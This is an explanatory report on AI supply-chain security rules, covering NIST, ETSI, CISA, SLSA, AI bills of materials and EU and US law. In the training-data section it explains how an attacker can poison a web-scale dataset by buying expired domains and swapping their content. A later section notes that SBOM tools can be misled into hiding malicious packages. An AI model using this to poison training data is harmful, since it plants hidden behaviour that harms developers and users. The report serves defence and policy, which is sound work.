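A company can test its own backup model, but it usually has to rely on a supplier's own account of how the supplier protects data and which other companies it depends on. Standards bodies and governments have tried to address this, mostly by extending rules written for ordinary software. The American and British documents are largely voluntary. The European Union has made some requirements compulsory but postponed its rules for high-risk AI until at least December 2027.

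### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST is adapting two of its documents for AI. The first, the Cybersecurity Framework, is a voluntary list of outcomes, such as managing credentials, and its AI version is called the Cyber AI Profile. The second, SP 800-53, is a much more detailed catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use and many companies follow. NIST is writing overlays for this catalogue, which select and explain the controls that matter most for a particular kind of system.

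The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. Six outcomes concern identity and access. For securing AI systems, four of the six have the lowest priority, with the comment that standard practices apply. The other two have the highest priority. One is that each AI system has its own traceable identity and credentials, and the other is that it has separate permissions under least privilege. These priorities are mostly consistent with IBM's position that AI needs known controls.

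SP 800-53 also includes least privilege as control AC-06, which covers users and the programs that act for them. An outline from NIST (2026) describes an overlay for AI that would extend the control's explanation to "users, services, models, and pipelines". It suggests separate identities for the programs that train, run and monitor a model, each limited to particular datasets, model files and machines.

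Suppose an insurer uses a model to predict which claims will be expensive. With one shared account, an intruder who broke into the prediction service could copy the whole claims history or replace the model. Separate identities might look like this:

| Program | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Cleaned claims records | New model files awaiting approval |
| Prediction service | The approved model and the current claim | Its own predictions |
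| Monitoring program | Predictions and error rates | Alerts |

The same intruder could now read claims only as they arrived and could not alter the model. LiteLLM's build pipeline lacked this kind of separation.

The outline covers 11 controls and does not change the wording of any requirement. It adds explanations to all 11 controls and, for one, a suggested schedule for vulnerability scans. But six of the 11 are outside the "moderate" baseline, the set of controls that NIST assumes an organisation already has. The overlay's main practical effect would therefore be to tell AI users to adopt existing controls they might otherwise have skipped, such as checking whether outsiders can extract training data.

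NIST's outline covers predictive AI, such as a tool that scores job applicants. One of its explanations recommends checking incoming data for commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That advice would be risky for language models, and the NCSC warns their developers against relying on the comparison with SQL injection. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI and agents.

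The control overlays may take some time. NIST intended to publish the first full draft by June 2026, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October, lists only a concept paper and the outline. The new title follows an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Cyber AI Profile has also become the Cyber SI Profile, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

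NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays. KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may still treat the profile as a benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. That April, ETSI, a European standards body, issued a technical specification with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions (ETSI, 2025). In December it adopted a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the standard as building on the British code. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies have to comply with the standard only if a contract or regulation requires it, because national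 adoption does not make it law.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires ("shall") developers to publish hashes of the model components they release and to document how they obtained public training data. It only recommends ("should") that they record the web address and date of each item and give their documentation to the organisations that run the model. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in this part of the standard without telling a customer what was in the training data.

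The records would still help the developer. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If someone reports that an attacker altered a website in May, a developer with dated records can check whether it collected the site before or after the change.

Other requirements address failures like those at Vercel and Uber. Organisations must keep an inventory of their AI assets and the connections between them, and give each AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. The "Allow All" permission that a Vercel employee gave to Context.ai would probably have breached the second requirement.

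The standard also requires organisations to log the actions of users and systems so that they can investigate incidents. The provision does not limit how long logs are kept or mention removing credentials from them. A company that did only what the provision requires could build up the kind of transcripts that attackers took from Notion and Cursor.

### Guidance on training data

In May 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies advise organisations to treat data as part of the supply chain by recording where it came from, signing approved versions, encrypting it, controlling access and deleting it securely.

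The guidance also explains a weakness in large web datasets. Many of these are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. An attacker can buy a domain that has expired since the list was compiled and replace its content. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that $60 would have been enough to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent, of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

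Whoever publishes the list can prevent this by including a hash of each image, but a developer who checks the hashes will also reject images that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed.

### SLSA and build provenance

Hashes show whether a file has changed, but not how it was built. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, software producers issue provenance, a record of how the file was built, like the one in PyPI's attestations.

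| Build level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs it |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps |

Requiring SLSA level 2 would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026, but perhaps not the October release, which LiteLLM's own pipeline built. In late 2025 SLSA added levels for source code, the highest of which requires a second person to review each change. The October attackers might have got around this review too, using their stolen logins.

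Level 3 protects the key that signs the provenance, but not every other credential in the build, such as a publishing token.

A developer could also issue a provenance record for a model, naming the training code and datasets. Like a model signature, the record would not show whether the data contained poisoned documents.

### An AI bill of materials for a chatbot

An AI bill of materials adds models, datasets and outside services to the usual list of software components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since 2023. SPDX, originally used to track software licences, added sections for AI and datasets in 2024.

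Suppose an insurer rebuilt its customer-service chatbot at 10:45 UTC on 24 March 2026, six minutes after attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7. A simplified inventory might contain:

| Component | Recorded version | Supplier | Information missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot application | Build of 24 March, 10:45 | The insurer | None |
| LiteLLM, Python package | 1.82.7, with hash | BerriAI | Who approved the release |
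| Search model, downloaded | Commit and file hashes | Model publisher | Most of the training data |
| Answering model, hosted | Dated model name | Model host | Training data; the host's cloud supplier |
| Policy documents | Snapshot of 1 March | The insurer | None |
| Document store, hosted | Service name and contract | Database company | The company's own suppliers |

When the insurer learns of the attack, it can search its inventories for `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.7`, a standard identifier for that version, and find the chatbot at once. Without inventories, an engineer who took 15 minutes to check each of 200 applications would need 50 hours. After the search, the insurer knows which credentials to replace first, but not whether the malware stole anything.

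The answer is reliable only if the inventory is current and complete. An inventory made the day before would list an older version, so the build system should produce a new one with every build. It should also keep the old ones, because the insurer may later need to know what it was running on 24 March. The inventory must also include the dependencies of dependencies. FutureSearch discovered the malware on a machine where a plug-in had installed LiteLLM, and an inventory of the company's finished products might not have covered that machine.

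The hosted model is harder to describe. The insurer cannot calculate a hash of weights it doesn't hold, so it records whatever name the host gives. If the host's cloud supplier has a breach, as Fireworks' supplier did in October, the insurer won't find the supplier's name in its records. Both formats could list the supplier, but the host would have to disclose it.

EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the large public datasets they used and the websites they collected most from. The insurer would get a rough idea of what the model learned from, but could not determine from the summary whether the data included one poisoned page or one customer's leaked letter.

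### Legal duties in the European Union

Four sets of EU rules bear most directly on AI security. Where the table gives two maximum fines, the higher one normally applies.

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must report | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, under Article 73 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
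| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
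| DORA | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Major technology incidents at financial firms | National law for firms; for critical suppliers, 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months | Since January 2025 |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout their life and to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, for example by poisoning their training data. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The article would not normally cover a chatbot that answers questions about burst pipes.

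Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. The Act also counts only deliberate attacks as cybersecurity and treats accidental failures under "robustness", while the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both under one term. Technical standards, which the Commission had requested by 30 April 2025, should settle such questions but are late.

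The delay is one reason the EU amended the Act in July 2026. COBALT gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also reduces duplication by treating high-risk systems that meet certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

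The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with each supplier on the information and technical access the provider needs. This could help a provider question its model host. The requirement does not apply to suppliers of free, open-source tools, so a provider could not use it to demand answers from the developers of LiteLLM's free version.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines such incidents mainly by the harm they cause, so it is unclear whether a theft of weights would count before someone misused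 them. A voluntary code of practice partly addresses this by asking developers to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, within five days. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

**The Cyber Resilience Act.** The Act now requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their product that attackers are exploiting and any severe incident affecting its security. Until September 2026 they mostly shared information about vulnerabilities voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready*. The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, according to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. For an incident, it is due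 a month after the fuller report.

An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code on users' machines. The new reporting duty was not yet in force when LiteLLM was compromised in March, but it was by the second compromise on 21 October. BerriAI sells a commercial version of LiteLLM, so it may well count as a manufacturer. If it does, its early warning was due about a day after it learned of the attack. The same would apply to Cursor and the altered Claude Code extension. These reports go to the authorities, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company filed one.

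The Act would probably not have covered the Fireworks breach. It applies to products, and to online services only where a product needs them to work and its manufacturer is responsible for them. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, does cover a model host that handles personal data for a customer. The host must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. The host has no fixed deadline, so the GDPR might not have shortened the weeks that Notion waited.

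From December 2027, manufacturers must also draw up a software bill of materials. It need only include "top-level" dependencies, and manufacturers do not have to publish it. A list limited to those dependencies would omit LiteLLM if it had been installed only because another package required it.

While legislators were debating the reporting duty in 2023, dozens of security experts warned that a government collection of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract spies and criminals. Reports must now go through the *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA also publishes guidance on three exceptional cases in which the law limits how widely a report's details circulate.

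The **Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, include security and audit terms in those contracts, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

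The register also has to include important subcontractors for critical functions. An EU insurer that relied on a hosted model to handle claims could therefore have to find out which cloud company the host used, a fact missing from the chatbot's inventory. In November 2025 European authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, which they supervise directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer.

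### Rules in the United States

No comparable federal law covers AI security in general. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a requirement that companies selling software to the government attest that they had developed it securely, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. Congress has, however, directed the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys.

New York's financial regulator requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, including certain incidents at their suppliers. A New York insurer may therefore have to report a breach at the company that hosts its AI model.

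California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, by which time a report would be too late to help anyone guard against the stolen model.

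### Whether the measures work

Software bills of materials can be inaccurate. In *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation* (2024), Yu, Song and colleagues tested four popular tools for producing them, including Trivy, on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools often produced different results, and all of them left out dependencies. The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide a malicious package by writing a project's dependency list in a way that the tools misread. A company can reduce the problem by comparing its inventory with the packages installed on its machines.

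There is less evidence that security standards prevent breaches. The British government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic controls such as prompt updates and restricted access, make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the scheme may account for only part of the difference. The scheme also tests ordinary controls, not AI-specific ones. The NIST overlays and the ETSI standard are too new for a similar comparison.

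Adoption is patchy even for the simplest measures, since most of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 survey had no finished policy on AI.

### Paperwork and disclosure

Critics of these rules argue that they produce paperwork instead of security. BerriAI had two common security certifications when attackers stole its publishing token. A small company may have only one or two people who understand its systems, and filling in forms takes time they could spend fixing permissions. A 24-hour deadline also falls when they are busiest. EU legislators have partly accepted the criticism. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

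Supporters reply that suppliers disclose little unless they have to. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI developers on what they publish, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stricter criteria explain some of the fall, but training data remained one of the subjects companies revealed least about.

The incidents of 2026 support this reply. In a lawyer's letter to Iowa's attorney general, Uber explained why its alerts had not gone off. Anthropic described its supplier's testing failure, and its own month-long delay to improve security, in a filing for investors. Both companies made these disclosures to meet legal obligations, and gave details that customers and other companies could use.

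The criticism applies most to duties that produce a document nobody outside the company can test, such as a general statement that its security is "appropriate". It applies less to duties that produce a hash, a dated incident report or a list of subcontractors, because a customer or regulator can compare these with what happened. The EU rules contain both kinds of duty. Until the technical standards for Article 15 are ready, a company short of staff would do better to start with an accurate inventory, which it can use the next time a supplier has a breach.
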